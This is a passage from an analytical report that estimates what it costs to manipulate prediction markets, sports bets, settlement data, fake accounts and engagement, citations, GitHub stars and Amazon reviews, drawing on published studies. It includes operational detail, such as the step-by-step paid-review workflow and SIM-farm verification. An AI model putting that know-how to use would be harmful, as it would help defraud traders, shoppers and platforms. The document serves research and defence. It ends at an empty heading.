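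The net cost of a push is unknown because Binance's public data do not identify traders, so nobody can match a Bitcoin purchase to a Polymarket wallet and see what the buyer lost when selling. But the two averages imply a limit if the wallets' owners paid for the pushes and still made a profit. Buying and reselling the Bitcoin must then have cost less than $5,096 per window, or 0.3% of the outlay. A trading fee of 0.1% each way would come to $3,400, so the pushers must have had low fees, made smaller purchases than the average suggests, or made very little money.

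Flipping one result was also worth less than $5,096. By the end of a suspect window, the 821 wallets together held around 9,000 more shares on the side of the push than on the other. Raising the chance of winning from 1% to 34% would add about $3,000 to the value of those shares. For that gain, somebody paying the 0.1% fee on $1.7 million would have done better not to trade Bitcoin.

An account on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, puts the net cost of one manipulation of another cryptocurrency, XRP, at $6,200, including losses from trading at worse prices. According to CoinMarketCap's *Polymarket Trader Nets $233K Exploiting Weekend Liquidity*, a trader accumulated 77,000 "up" shares, which were bets that XRP's price would rise, at an average of 48 cents. Two minutes before the contract settled, a wallet reportedly linked to the trader bought $1 million of XRP, raising its price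 by about 0.5%. The up side won, and the trader sold the XRP.

The trader thus spent about 160 times the net cost on XRP. The 77,000 shares bought at 48 cents gain only about $40,000 when they pay $1 each, so the $233,000 profit in the headline probably includes other trades. Even $40,000 is more than six times the reported cost, and the trader had most of the $1 million back within minutes.

A $1.7 million push to Bitcoin's price probably cost between several hundred and a few thousand dollars. At the rate for XRP, 0.62% of the outlay, it would have cost about $10,500, twice what the suspected manipulators gained per window. Bitcoin is much more heavily traded than XRP, so a large purchase should cost proportionally less.

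### Choosing the suspects by their profits

The 821 wallets each traded in at least five suspect windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Selecting wallets this way guarantees that the group shows a profit. If 243,000 people bet on coin tosses, some will finish well ahead, and a group chosen afterwards from those winners would have large winnings but no special ability.

Dai and colleagues say that the rule selects wallets by profit, not by manipulation. They tried twenty combinations of thresholds, which gave between 151 and 2,276 wallets and total gains between $4.1 million and $10 million, so the result does not depend on the exact thresholds. But because all twenty versions select by profit, they can't show how much of the gain was luck.

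They also found that the 821 wallets roughly broke even in normal windows, making about $90,000 in total. They take this as a sign that the wallets' advantage came from manipulation. Luck would also produce roughly the same result, since people chosen for being lucky in one set of bets should do about as well as anyone else in the rest.

The study's estimate that ordinary traders lost $7.6 million in the suspect windows has the same problem. Its "retail" group is everyone left after the winners and market makers are removed, and removing the biggest winners from any group makes the rest look worse. The results for market makers are more reliable, because the study identifies them mainly by how they trade. They earned $215 per normal window and lost $381 per suspect window, and their total loss barely changed across the twenty versions.

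Dai and colleagues do not report either of two better tests. One would choose the wallets using half of the suspect windows and measure their profits in the other half. The other would apply the profit rule to randomly chosen windows to measure how much manipulation it falsely detects.

However, one of their later checks comes close to the second test. After Polymarket changed its settlement rule, they applied the profit rule to a new set of windows with heavy last-minute trading. Favourites lost more often than usual in those windows, which heavy trading on real news could also cause, but hardly any more money changed hands between traders than in normal windows. The profit rule still picked out 184 wallets with profits of $1.1 million, compared with $7.4 million in an equally long period before the change. Trading per window was also higher before the change, and adjusting for that raises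 the $1.1 million to about $1.8 million, a quarter of the earlier figure. This rough estimate suggests that selection inflates the profits substantially but doesn't account for most of them.

### Settling on an average

Dai and colleagues posted the first version of their study on 30 June 2026, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later. On 30 July Polymarket announced that it would settle the contracts on average prices. The five-minute contract moved to a 30-second average on 7 August and a 60-second average on 14 August.

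An average makes a brief push less effective. If somebody raises the price of Bitcoin by $12 for the last ten seconds of a minute, the average for the minute rises by:

**$12 × 10 ÷ 60 = $2**

A manipulator who needs the settlement price to be $12 higher must therefore raise the market price by $72 for those ten seconds. If each extra dollar of movement takes the same amount of buying, the outlay is six times that of a $12 rise. The loss is about 36 times as large, because the manipulator buys six times as much Bitcoin at prices that are on average six times as far above normal. The manipulator could instead hold the price $12 higher for the whole minute, but would have to keep buying while other traders sell.

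The study compares the 79 days before the change with the 79 days from 14 August. It applies the profit rule to the first period, which picks out 921 wallets, and follows them into the second:

| | 79 days before | 79 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets still trading | 921 | 323 |
| Profit in suspect windows | $7.4 million | $8,000 |
| Profit per suspect window | $3,168 | $6 |
| Profit in normal windows | −$1.1 million | $425,000 |

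The way the wallets were chosen exaggerates this fall. The researchers picked the 921 wallets for their profits in the first period, so those profits would probably have shrunk in the second even if Polymarket had changed nothing. Almost two-thirds of the wallets also stopped trading. Their owners may have left because the trick no longer worked, but some accounts always go quiet over several months.

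The outcomes of the contracts don't depend on which wallets the researchers chose. Before the change to averaging, a large late push against a favourite priced at 90 cents or more succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 0.7% for underdogs in normal windows. Afterwards the figures were 2.5% and 2%. This confirms that averaging works, but it is little evidence of motive, because averaging also weakens the effect of innocent late trades.

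Trading on Binance gives better evidence of motive. The increase in the final imbalance, measured against the months before any of the contracts existed, fell from 30% to 13%. The extra late trading in undecided windows and the reversals disappeared. Real news would have kept arriving in the last ten seconds of a window however Polymarket settled its bets. The trading faded when it stopped being useful, which is the best evidence in the study that much of it was manipulation. There was little sign that the manipulators had switched to pushing the price for the whole minute.

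In the June version of the paper, Dai and colleagues recommended making the contracts longer instead. A longer window gives Bitcoin more time to move away from its starting price, so fewer windows end close enough to that price for a push to change the outcome. In their data, Bitcoin typically moved 0.058% in five minutes and 0.108% in fifteen. While only the longer contracts existed, the final imbalance rose by just 7% when fifteen-minute contracts settled, and there was no detectable reversal.

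The paper's appendix gives some reason to doubt that length protected those contracts. In 132 windows after the five-minute contract launched, a fifteen-minute contract was settling at close to even odds while the five-minute one was nearly decided. The final imbalance in those windows was about three times its usual size, and more of the price movement reversed. So traders may have been manipulating fifteen-minute contracts by then. Possibly few people had thought of the trick before February, and it spread to the longer contracts after the five-minute ones made it familiar.

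### Earlier attempts in election markets

A campaign that wants its candidate to look popular has a harder job, because it must keep the price up for days or weeks while other traders bet against it.

Rhode and Strumpf, whose experiment in Iowa moved prices for less than a day, also studied more than a century of alleged manipulation. Their cases include the organised betting on presidential elections on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944, when each party accused the other of betting to improve its own candidate's odds. In the attacks they studied, prices moved at first but soon returned to about their previous level.

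In an October 2004 attack on TradeSports, an online exchange, heavy selling drove the price of a share in George W. Bush's re-election from around 55 points out of 100 to about 10 within minutes. The price soon recovered. The selling gave other traders a bargain, since a share bought at 10 points paid 100 when Bush won. The quick recovery fits Rasooly and Rozzi's guess that a huge price change attracts the traders who reverse it.

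In 1999, the Free Democrats, a small liberal party, were struggling to reach the 5% of the vote needed to enter Berlin's city parliament. *Manipulation in Political Stock Markets* (Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel, 2004) describes an email that urged members to buy the party's shares in an election market so that voters would think it had a chance. The paper reports evidence of manipulation in two separate markets. The party itself needed to spend almost nothing, because members would be using their own money. It won 2.2% of the vote, so if the higher price persuaded any voters, there were too few of them to get the party into parliament.

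The largest documented sum was lost on Intrade, an Irish exchange, during the 2012 American election. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, analysed its trades over the last two weeks of the campaign. One trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney and lost nearly $4 million. The trader kept large standing offers to buy, which slowed any fall in Romney's price. Throughout this period, Romney's chances looked better on Intrade than on Betfair, its larger rival.

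That comes to nearly $300,000 a day to keep one price somewhat too high. The net cost equaled the outlay because Romney lost and the shares paid nothing. If he had won, the trader would have made a large profit. The trader may have been a rich and stubborn believer in Romney, but $4 million would have been a small expense for a presidential campaign, and news reports often quoted Intrade's odds.

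### Changing the event or its measurement

Someone who can decide the result of a bet doesn't need to move its price. In November 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged two pitchers for the Cleveland Guardians baseball team, Emmanuel Clase and Luis Ortiz, with rigging individual pitches for gamblers. Bookmakers were taking bets on details such as whether the next pitch would be a ball or a strike. According to the indictment, gamblers paid each man $5,000 for one pitch that Ortiz threw in June 2025 and won about $26,000 betting on it. Both players denied the charges.

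If the allegations are true, $10,000 is the price the gamblers actually paid for the whole effect. It bought them a near-certain result and was well under half of what they won. Pitches outside the strike zone are so common that nobody watching would suspect anything. Prosecutors put the gamblers' winnings from the whole scheme at more than $400,000.

Changing the data used to settle a bet can be even cheaper. Polymarket used a map of the front line in Ukraine, made by an American think tank called the Institute for the Study of War, to settle bets on which towns Russia had captured. In November 2025, shortly before a bet on the town of Myrnohrad settled, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance there. The edit soon disappeared, and the institute said it had not authorised the change. The editor is only suspected of having bet on the result, but a person with access to the map would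 have needed just a few minutes to make the edit.

Limiting the payoff can help against both kinds of cheating, which averaging can't prevent. After the baseball indictment, the major American bookmakers agreed to cap bets on individual pitches at $200. At even odds, gamblers would need 50 winning bets of that size to recover a $10,000 bribe, and would have to spread them over enough accounts to avoid attention.

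## Fake accounts and followers: price lists and test purchases

Plenty of websites sell accounts to people who want to spread bets, votes or reviews over many of them. Other sites sell follows, likes and other actions by fake accounts. Both advertise openly, so their asking prices are easy to collect. Several groups of researchers have also placed orders to see what buyers actually receive.

### Why a fake account has a price

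A seller of fake accounts needs a program that fills in registration forms, plus whatever else the platform requires. Most of this is very cheap. *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* (Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, 2014) listed human CAPTCHA solvers at 70 cents per thousand puzzles and at least 15,000 internet addresses at $250 a month. Yahoo accounts sold for $8 per thousand, or less than a cent each.

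A phone number is harder to get. Most platforms now text a code to a new user's number and won't open the account until the user enters the code. Vendors get around this with SIM farms, banks of equipment that hold thousands of SIM cards. A customer picks a platform and a country, pays for one verification, enters the vendor's number in the sign-up form, and receives the code from the vendor.

A phone verification costs much less than a SIM card because the vendor can use the same card on hundreds of platforms. If a card costs $2, selling one verification on each of five popular platforms at 40 cents covers that cost, and selling another 200 on obscure platforms at five cents each brings in $10 of profit. A phone check therefore adds only a fraction of a SIM card's price to the cost of a fake account.

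Some vendors use virtual numbers, which telecoms companies supply in bulk to businesses. These are cheaper than numbers on physical SIMs, but they often carry data that reveals their origin, and many platforms now block them. A physical SIM's number looks much like any other customer's.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, who work with NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, tested how well platforms resist automated registration (*Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, 2026). In autumn 2025 they built a program that bought its own text-message and email verifications. It could open accounts on TikTok and YouTube without meeting a CAPTCHA. X and Instagram usually set one, which a paid service could solve. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the program's accounts as soon as it created them.

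### A year of asking prices

Anton Dek, Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index to track the price of text-message verifications for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. Their paper *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) analyzes the index's data from July 2024 to July 2025.

According to the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index's *Methodology*, the researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and chose five of the top ten. They wanted vendors that published prices and stock, preferably without a login, and offered verifications of similar quality. The University of Cambridge says four vendors are in use at any one time, with others in reserve.

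Verification cost an average of $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, compared with 26 cents in the United States and eight cents in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID. Prices varied less between platforms. The worldwide average was eight cents for Meta, the dating app Grindr and the shopping service Shopify, between 10 and 12 cents for X, Instagram, TikTok, LinkedIn and Amazon, 89 cents for Telegram, and $1.02 for WhatsApp.

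Telegram and WhatsApp tie each account to a visible phone number, so anyone posing as a local needs a local number. On Facebook, someone can register an account in Russia and use it to argue about an American election without most readers noticing. Japan's strict rules therefore make it expensive to pose as a Japanese WhatsApp user, but they do little to protect a Facebook discussion among Japanese voters, because a manipulator can buy accounts registered in whichever country is cheapest.

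The country with the cheapest verifications can change quickly. Russia banned registering accounts on behalf of other people, and by September 2025 the vendors had suspended verifications with Russian numbers, though they still sold numbers from other countries.

The averages also depend on weighting, because the researchers weight each price by the number of verifications the vendor has in stock. If one vendor lists 900,000 verifications at five cents and another lists 100,000 at 50 cents, the average is 9.5 cents, even if customers buy only the expensive ones. A large stock may reflect good supply or a lack of demand.

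Dek and colleagues also examined prices on eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but they found no link between prices and elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They think people running influence campaigns were buying local accounts, which would explain why prices rose only on the two apps where phone numbers are visible. This is plausible, but they inferred the demand from prices without observing the buyers.

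The 12% price increase was too small to deter anyone. In 2024, researchers uncovered a network of 1,140 automated accounts on X. Verifying that many accounts on Telegram would cost about $1,015 at the average price, and the increase would add about $120. The increase is more useful as a warning that someone may be preparing a campaign.

### From asking price to working account

When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large provider's verifications worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90% of the time. The researchers put much of the difference down to virtual and physical SIMs. If a customer pays for failed attempts too, then:

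**price per working account = price per attempt ÷ share of attempts that work**

At eight cents per attempt, a working account would cost 38 cents from the first provider and under nine cents from the second. The first provider would have to charge less than a quarter of the second's price to be the better buy.

Failures have another cost, because some platforms ban the internet address behind a failed registration. A customer of the first provider would have almost four failures for every success. If each failure used up an address worth two cents, that would add 7.5 cents per working account. If vendors refunded failures, most of the difference between the two providers would disappear, but customers would still lose addresses and time.

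Buying finished accounts can be cheaper than verifying new ones. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues averaged the asking prices of finished accounts on three markets in 2025:

| Platform | Average price of a finished account, in euro cents |
|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 |
| X | 1.3 |
| YouTube | 6.7 |
| TikTok | 7.2 |
| Facebook | 8.6 |
| Bluesky | 11.6 |
| VKontakte, a Russian network | 71.5 |

An Instagram account could cost less than a cent, even though verification alone cost ten US cents on average. The sellers may have registered those accounts without a phone check, used cheaper phone numbers than the average, or already used the accounts for something else. An attacker looks for the cheapest account that will work, so the average price of a verification can overstate the cost of an attack. Estimates of the cost of rigging AI leaderboards also depend on whether they use the average price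 or the cheapest one.

### Using prices to judge a defence

In *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues followed 27 merchants who sold Twitter accounts in bulk. With Twitter's permission, they placed orders every two weeks from June 2012 to April 2013 and bought 121,027 accounts, typically at $40 per thousand, according to the RCMP, Canada's national police force. They spent just under $5,000 in total, according to SC Magazine's *Twitter accounts created to spread spam malware are easy to create and sell*.

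In the months when they were active, the merchants appeared to be responsible for 10–20% of the accounts that Twitter later flagged for spam. The researchers estimated that the merchants earned between $127,000 and $459,000 from these accounts, which at four cents each would mean roughly 3 to 11 million accounts. The researchers had a budget of $5,000 for test purchases, and after they reported their findings, Twitter suspended more than 95% of the suspect accounts.

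In 2014, some of the same researchers studied whether phone checks worked (*Dialing Back Abuse on Phone Verified Accounts*). They bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts over ten months, and Google gave them a random sample of 300,000 more. Phone-verified accounts cost 10 to 100 times as much as other accounts, but the researchers found that criminals were making heavy use of free internet phone services to get numbers without the cost the check was meant to impose.

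This makes the market price a useful warning sign for a platform. If every account requires a phone number that costs 20 cents, sellers can't charge less than that for long. If some sellers find a source of free numbers, they can undercut the rest, and the price falls. A platform that watches the price might notice the change before it finds the fake accounts. The price could also fall because SIM cards got cheaper or there were fewer customers, so the platform would still need to buy some accounts and examine how the sellers made them.

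### What €252 of likes and comments bought

Many customers don't want accounts at all. They want followers, likes, views and comments, and leave the accounts to the seller.

NATO's Riga centre has been buying fake engagement to test the market since 2019. In the latest test, between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues registered 28 fake accounts on seven platforms, published 126 non-political posts, and ordered engagement from ten providers. For €252 they received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares from 30,011 different accounts. They give the same cost for a separate test on adverts, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

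If the figure is accurate, items in the 2025 order cost an average of about a quarter of a cent each. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing combat inauthentic behaviour online* describes the 2019 test, in which €300 bought 54,380 items, or just over half a cent each. The average price seems to have halved, even though comments, the most expensive item, made up a larger share of the 2025 order. In the centre's 2022 test, €10 bought 90,000 views or 10,000 likes but only 200 comments.

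After delivery, the researchers checked how many of the fake accounts each platform removed within five weeks, and how much of the engagement was still visible after four:

| Platform | Fake accounts removed | Fake engagement still visible |
|---|---|---|
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% |
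| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |

(Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give both figures for TikTok.)

Deleting fake accounts did not always remove the engagement that customers had bought. VKontakte deleted nearly all the fake accounts, but most of their likes and comments stayed up. Bluesky deleted more than half of the fake accounts on its platform and left all of their engagement in place. Someone who buys likes doesn't care what happens to the accounts, so a platform that counts deleted accounts can overestimate how much it has hurt the customer.

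The price of engagement that lasts is the purchase price divided by the share that remains. If likes had cost the same everywhere, a like that lasted four weeks would have cost 2.3 times as much on X as on Bluesky. The real gap was probably wider, because a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers was most expensive on X and cheapest on Bluesky. Fake views were an exception to the high prices on X, where €10 bought 156,000 of them.

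On average, the seven platforms removed 50% of the fake accounts in 2025, up from 13% in 2024. Delivery also slowed, with 76.5% of the order arriving within three days, down from about 96%. The researchers take this as a sign of better detection. The change matters most to customers in a hurry, because a shop building up its follower count over a year can wait and reorder any followers that disappear.

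When the researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms, no platform removed more than a quarter of them within five days. TikTok removed the fake activity from a set of posts that the researchers shared with it directly, but not from the other posts.

### Citations at $6 each

Universities often count citations when they hire and promote academics. *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed staff at ten leading universities and received 574 replies. Most respondents who had assessed other academics considered citations, and over 60% of that group got the numbers mainly from Google Scholar, a free search engine that counts citations automatically.

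The researchers then invented an academic at a fictional university. They used ChatGPT to write 20 papers on fake news that cited only one another, and uploaded them to three websites that host unpublished research. Google Scholar soon listed 380 citations for the fictional academic, which is the total if each of the 20 papers cites the other 19. That made the academic the 36th most cited person in the field of "Fake News". One of the websites deleted the papers after two weeks, but Google Scholar kept counting their citations.

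These citations are free and take only some effort, but a suspicious colleague could easily see that they all came from the author's own papers. A "citation mill" sells citations planted in other people's papers. Ibrahim and colleagues traced one through a real academic with a suspicious profile, and it offered 50 citations for $300 or 100 for $500. They ordered 50 for their invented author. The vendor promised delivery within 45 days, and all 50 arrived in five papers, four after 33 days and the last after 40.

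The quality was poor. Four of the five papers appeared consecutively in one special issue of a journal that mostly publishes chemistry, and two of the five listed references that were never cited in the text. Anyone who looked only at the author's total would not have noticed these problems.

The vendor also promised to raise the customer's h-index, the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each. An author starting with no citations needs at least h × h of them, so the cost rises steeply. At the bulk price of $5 per citation:

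| h-index wanted | Citations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | $125 |
| 10 | 100 | $500 |
| 20 | 400 | $2,000 |

Moving from 10 to 11 takes another 21 citations, or $105, and moving from 20 to 21 takes 41, or $205. Established academics may pay less for their next point, because they often have papers only a few citations short. The table assumes the customer can choose which papers receive the citations and can buy any number at the bulk rate.

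In April 2025, an advertiser offered 100 Google Scholar citations for $300 (Richardson 2025, *Google Scholar is (still) doing nothing about citation manipulation*). That is 40% less than the mill's price for the same number, but it is only an asking price from one advertisement, and the citations may have been a different kind.

### Whether fake popularity attracts real attention

People who buy followers or likes usually hope to attract real ones. Test purchases rarely measure whether this works, because the researchers use dull posts from unknown accounts. The best evidence comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share software projects and give a "star" to those they like. Employers, investors and other programmers often treat the number of stars as a sign of quality.

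*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) lists sellers' prices collected in July 2024. Stars sold for 10 cents to $2 each, usually with a minimum order of 50 or 100, and delivery times ranged from "instant" to 30 days.

The researchers then searched GitHub's records for two suspicious patterns. In one, an account stars a single project and then does almost nothing else. In the other, a group of at least 50 accounts repeatedly stars the same projects within the same few weeks, as a seller's accounts would when filling orders. They found six million suspected fake stars given between July 2019 and December 2024. Some real users will have matched the patterns by chance, so the researchers narrowed the list to 18,617 projects where fake stars made up most of the new stars in at least one month and more than a tenth of all stars. By January 2025, 90%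 of those projects had disappeared from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample.

He and colleagues used monthly data on projects with fake stars to estimate how many real stars followed. A 1% increase in fake stars was followed by a 0.07% increase in new real stars the next month, a 0.03% increase the month after, and a decrease of about 0.04% a month from then on. By comparison, a 1% increase in real stars was followed by a 0.36% increase the next month.

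For a project that usually gains 100 real stars a month and buys 100 fake ones, these estimates imply that one more fake star would bring in roughly 0.1 real stars over two months. Each extra real star would therefore cost about $1 at the lowest asking price and $20 at the highest. About three months later, the losses would have cancelled out the gain.

This calculation is rough, and the estimates are correlations. People who buy stars may be worse at running projects, which would make their projects less popular later even if the fake stars did no harm. Still, the results give a company little reason to expect that fake popularity will lead to real popularity.

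Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and He and colleagues infer that they were mainly traps set by criminals to spread malicious software. About 84% of the projects with fake stars were active for less than ten days. A trap only needs to look trustworthy until somebody downloads it, so a later fall in popularity doesn't matter to the criminals.

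### Can the price lists be trusted?

Herley and Florêncio, writing about the trade in stolen card numbers, argued that cheats make underground price lists unreliable. A cheat can advertise any price and any quantity, so multiplying the average price by the advertised stock can give a wildly wrong estimate of the market's value. Cheats also reduce what buyers will pay honest sellers. If half of all sellers take the money and disappear, a buyer who values a working account at ten cents shouldn't pay more than five.

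The Cambridge index weights prices by the stock that vendors claim to have, so a vendor who invented a million cheap verifications would pull down the average. Choosing vendors with a lot of web traffic gives some protection, since a site that never delivered would presumably lose its customers, but the provider with a 21% success rate was also large.

Test purchases suggest that sellers in this market generally charge what they advertise and deliver what they promise. The 121,027 Twitter accounts cost about four cents each, almost exactly the typical asking price. The citation mill delivered everything it had promised, on time. Most of the likes and comments bought in the 2025 NATO test arrived within three days.

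Sellers of fake followers have better reasons to be honest than sellers of stolen cards. Someone selling a card number worth thousands of dollars for a few dollars has to explain why they don't use it themselves, while someone selling likes can produce more at almost no cost. Customers can also count their new followers within hours, and they may come back for more. Latvia's financial intelligence unit traced some of the NATO researchers' cryptocurrency payments and estimated that one provider had received $265,261 in two years. The researchers' ten payments averaged about $23, so the provider's total could represent more than 11,000 orders of that size. It would be difficult to get that many orders while cheating every customer, though the payments don't prove that other customers got what they ordered.

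Failed deliveries are harder to interpret, because the platform may have blocked the order or the seller may never have tried to deliver it. In the NATO test on adverts, the researchers ordered fake comments on five platforms. After three days, 340% of the order had arrived on Instagram, about a quarter on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues credit Facebook and TikTok with strong resistance, but these results don't show which explanation is right. The researchers could have checked by ordering the same comments from several sellers, or by asking the platforms what they had blocked.

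Researchers also tend to choose sellers who look established, so their results probably resemble what an experienced customer would get. A beginner who picked the cheapest advertisement might do much worse. Their orders tend to be small, so the results don't show whether a seller who can supply 100 comments could supply a million at the same price.

For GitHub stars, the objection remains largely unanswered. Hao He and colleagues decided against test purchases because the money would have gone to malicious actors and the stars would have created spam for other developers. They found six million suspected fake stars, which shows that people do supply them, but not all of these were sold, because some users swap stars or give them in return for gifts. At the advertised prices, six million stars would cost between $600,000 and $12 million.

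## Fake reviews: deals traced from offer to sales

Someone with a stock of fake accounts can post reviews cheaply, but Amazon's filters are good at catching these reviews. Many sellers pay real customers instead. The customer buys the product, gives it five stars and gets the money back. Because the purchase is real, the review carries Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label.

Rajvardhan Oak, a PhD student, found this trade through a Facebook advert offering a robot vacuum cleaner in return for a five-star review. According to UC Davis' *Inside the Underground Market for Fake Amazon Reviews*, Oak tested the offer on a cheaper product, buying a $20 neck pillow, posting the review and receiving the refund.

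### From the post to the refund

Two studies describe the usual deal in detail. One is *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022) by Sherry He, Brett Hollenbeck and Davide Proserpio, which also appears, with full workings, in Sherry He's *Essays on Platform Policies, Ratings and Innovation* (2023). The other is Oak and Shafiq's *The Fault in the Stars* (2021). A typical deal goes like this:

1. The seller, or an agent working for the seller, posts a picture of the product in a private Facebook group with words such as "need reviews".
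2. A group member replies by private message. The agent sends search terms instead of a link, because Amazon could trace a link.
3. The member finds the product, looks at a few similar ones to seem like an ordinary shopper, pays the full price and sends the agent a screenshot of the order.
4. Ten to fifteen days after delivery, the member posts a five-star review, preferably a long one with photos.
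5. Once the review is live, the seller refunds the price through PayPal, usually adding the sales tax and PayPal's fee.

About 15% of the products that Sherry He and colleagues followed came with a commission for the reviewer on top of the refund. The average commission was $6.24, and the highest was $15.

### What one review costs the seller

The refund looks like the main expense, but most of it comes back, because the seller also receives the reviewer's payment through Amazon. Sherry He and colleagues work out what remains:

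**cost of a review = cost of making the product + price × (sales tax + PayPal fee + Amazon's fee) + any commission**

They put sales tax at 6.56% and PayPal's fee at 2.9%. Amazon takes 8% or 15%, depending on the category. Their example compares two products that both sell for $25, one of which costs $15 to make and the other $20. With the 8% fee and no commission, the costs are:

| | Product that costs $15 | Product that costs $20 |
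|---|---|---|
| Making the product | $15.00 | $20.00 |
| Amazon's fee | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Sales tax | $1.64 | $1.64 |
| PayPal fee | $0.73 | $0.73 |
| **Cost of one review** | **$19.37** | **$24.37** |
| Profit on an ordinary sale | $8.00 | $3.00 |
| Extra sales needed to break even | 2.4 | 8.1 |

Each fake review costs less for a seller whose product is cheaper to make, and each extra sale earns that seller more. If the product is cheaper to make because it is worse, the worse product gains most from fake reviews.

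The seller needs little cash to run the scheme because the reviewer pays first and waits weeks for the refund. By then, Amazon may already have passed the seller its $23 from the sale.

The formula leaves out the agent's fee. Oak and Shafiq found that agents earn $4 or $5 per review, $4.42 on average. Adding the average fee brings the cost for the first product to $23.79 and the break-even point to three sales. Shipping and storage would raise the cost further. But each paid purchase also counts as a sale, which may lift the product in Amazon's rankings whatever the review says.

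### Following 1,500 products

Sherry He and colleagues found the groups by searching Facebook for "Amazon Review". Between March and October 2020 they counted about 23 active groups on an average day. Each group averaged around 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews a day. That would be about 13,000 requests a day in total, though sellers often post the same request in several groups. Facebook deleted groups from time to time, and new ones soon replaced them.

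From October 2019 to June 2020, research assistants scrolled through the groups, picked posts more or less at random and used the sellers' search terms to find the products on Amazon, about 1,500 in all. The researchers took the first and last posts about a product as the start and end of its campaign, and tracked its reviews, price and sales rank throughout. Half of the campaigns lasted six days or less, but a few long ones raised the average to 23 days.

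Most of these products were neither new nor badly rated. They averaged 4.4 stars, against 4.2 for competing products, and the median product already had 45 reviews. Only 94 were in their first month on the site. Some of those ratings may have come from earlier campaigns.

After the first post, the average rating in new reviews rose from 4.3 to a peak of 4.5 stars, and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. The rise in ratings began to fade after two weeks. After a month, sales and the product's position in search results were still better than before.

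Sales started falling as soon as the campaigns ended, and the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Eight weeks after the last post, new reviews averaged 4.1 stars, according to *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*. By then, more than a fifth of new ratings were one-star among products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days. This counts against the theory that fake reviews mostly help good new products get noticed. Only the products' search position was still better two months later.

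### A purge that worked as an experiment

Higher sales after the first post don't prove that the reviews caused the increase. On average, sellers also cut their prices and bought more advertising at the same time, and they tended to start campaigns when sales had been falling and might have recovered anyway.

Amazon unintentionally created a comparison group in mid-March 2020, when it deleted far more reviews than usual and did so without its usual delay. The sellers of 78 products had started their campaigns between 1 and 22 March. They tried to buy reviews as other sellers did, but their review counts barely rose. Sherry He and colleagues compared these products with the 1,412 whose campaigns began at other times. After matching the two groups on age, ratings and number of reviews, they had 48 of the 78 products and 987 of the others.

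A lower Amazon sales rank is better, with the best-selling product in a category ranked 1. After the first post, the rank number rose by about 22% for products whose campaigns failed and fell by about 16% for the others. A product ranked 10,000th would have slipped to about 12,200th without the reviews and climbed to about 8,400th with them. The researchers report 16% as the overall effect, but that is the change from before the campaign. Compared with a failed campaign, the improvement was 31%.

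The main weakness is that the purge coincided with the first pandemic lockdowns. On 17 March, Amazon stopped taking new stock of most non-essential goods into its warehouses for several weeks. The analysis allows for anything that affected all products equally in a given week, but a stock shortage could have hurt the 48 unlucky products just as their campaigns began. The researchers repeated the analysis with false purge dates and found no effect, which rules out some kinds of error but not a stock shortage at the time of the real purge.

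### Whether it pays

The researchers estimated unit sales by adding more and more of a product to an Amazon basket until the site showed that no more were in stock, and repeating this every two days. They report that sales rose from about 16 units a week to 20 when a campaign began.

The sales figures of 16 and 20 a week may be daily figures, since the appendix describes calculating sales per day. As weekly figures, they are hard to reconcile with the number of reviews. Before their campaigns the products got nearly six reviews a week, so 16 sales a week would mean that more than a third of customers left a review, which is implausibly high. The campaigns also added about five reviews a week. If most of those were bought, the reviewers' own purchases would account for the whole increase in sales.

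In that case sales rose by 28 a week. Subtracting the five paid purchases leaves 23 ordinary sales. The seller of the $15 product would earn $184 from those and spend $97 on the five reviews. The seller of the $20 product would earn $69 and spend $122. If the figures really are weekly, neither seller would recover any of the money during the campaign. Both calculations ignore sales in later weeks and the damage from later one-star reviews. The evidence that bought reviews increase sales is fairly good, but the claim that they are profitable depends on the seller's margin and on a number that may be mislabelled.

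The price per effect is easier to work out for the rating itself. If the displayed rating is a simple average, then:

**five-star reviews needed = existing reviews × (target − current rating) ÷ (5 − target)**

A product with 45 reviews and 4.4 stars needs nine more five-star reviews to reach 4.5, which would cost about $174. A product with 450 reviews needs 90, or about $1,740. These figures are rough because Amazon's weighting is more complicated than a simple average.

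Deletions come too late to make much difference. Amazon eventually removed about 43% of the reviews on the products in the study, compared with 23% on competing products, but the median deleted review had been up for 53 days, and the mean was more than 100 days. Oak and Shafiq tracked 1,600 products that agents were promoting, and nearly half lost no reviews in six weeks. Amazon removed only 20 of the products, and some sellers bought more reviews to replace the deleted ones.

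### Agents, reviewers and the ways they cheat

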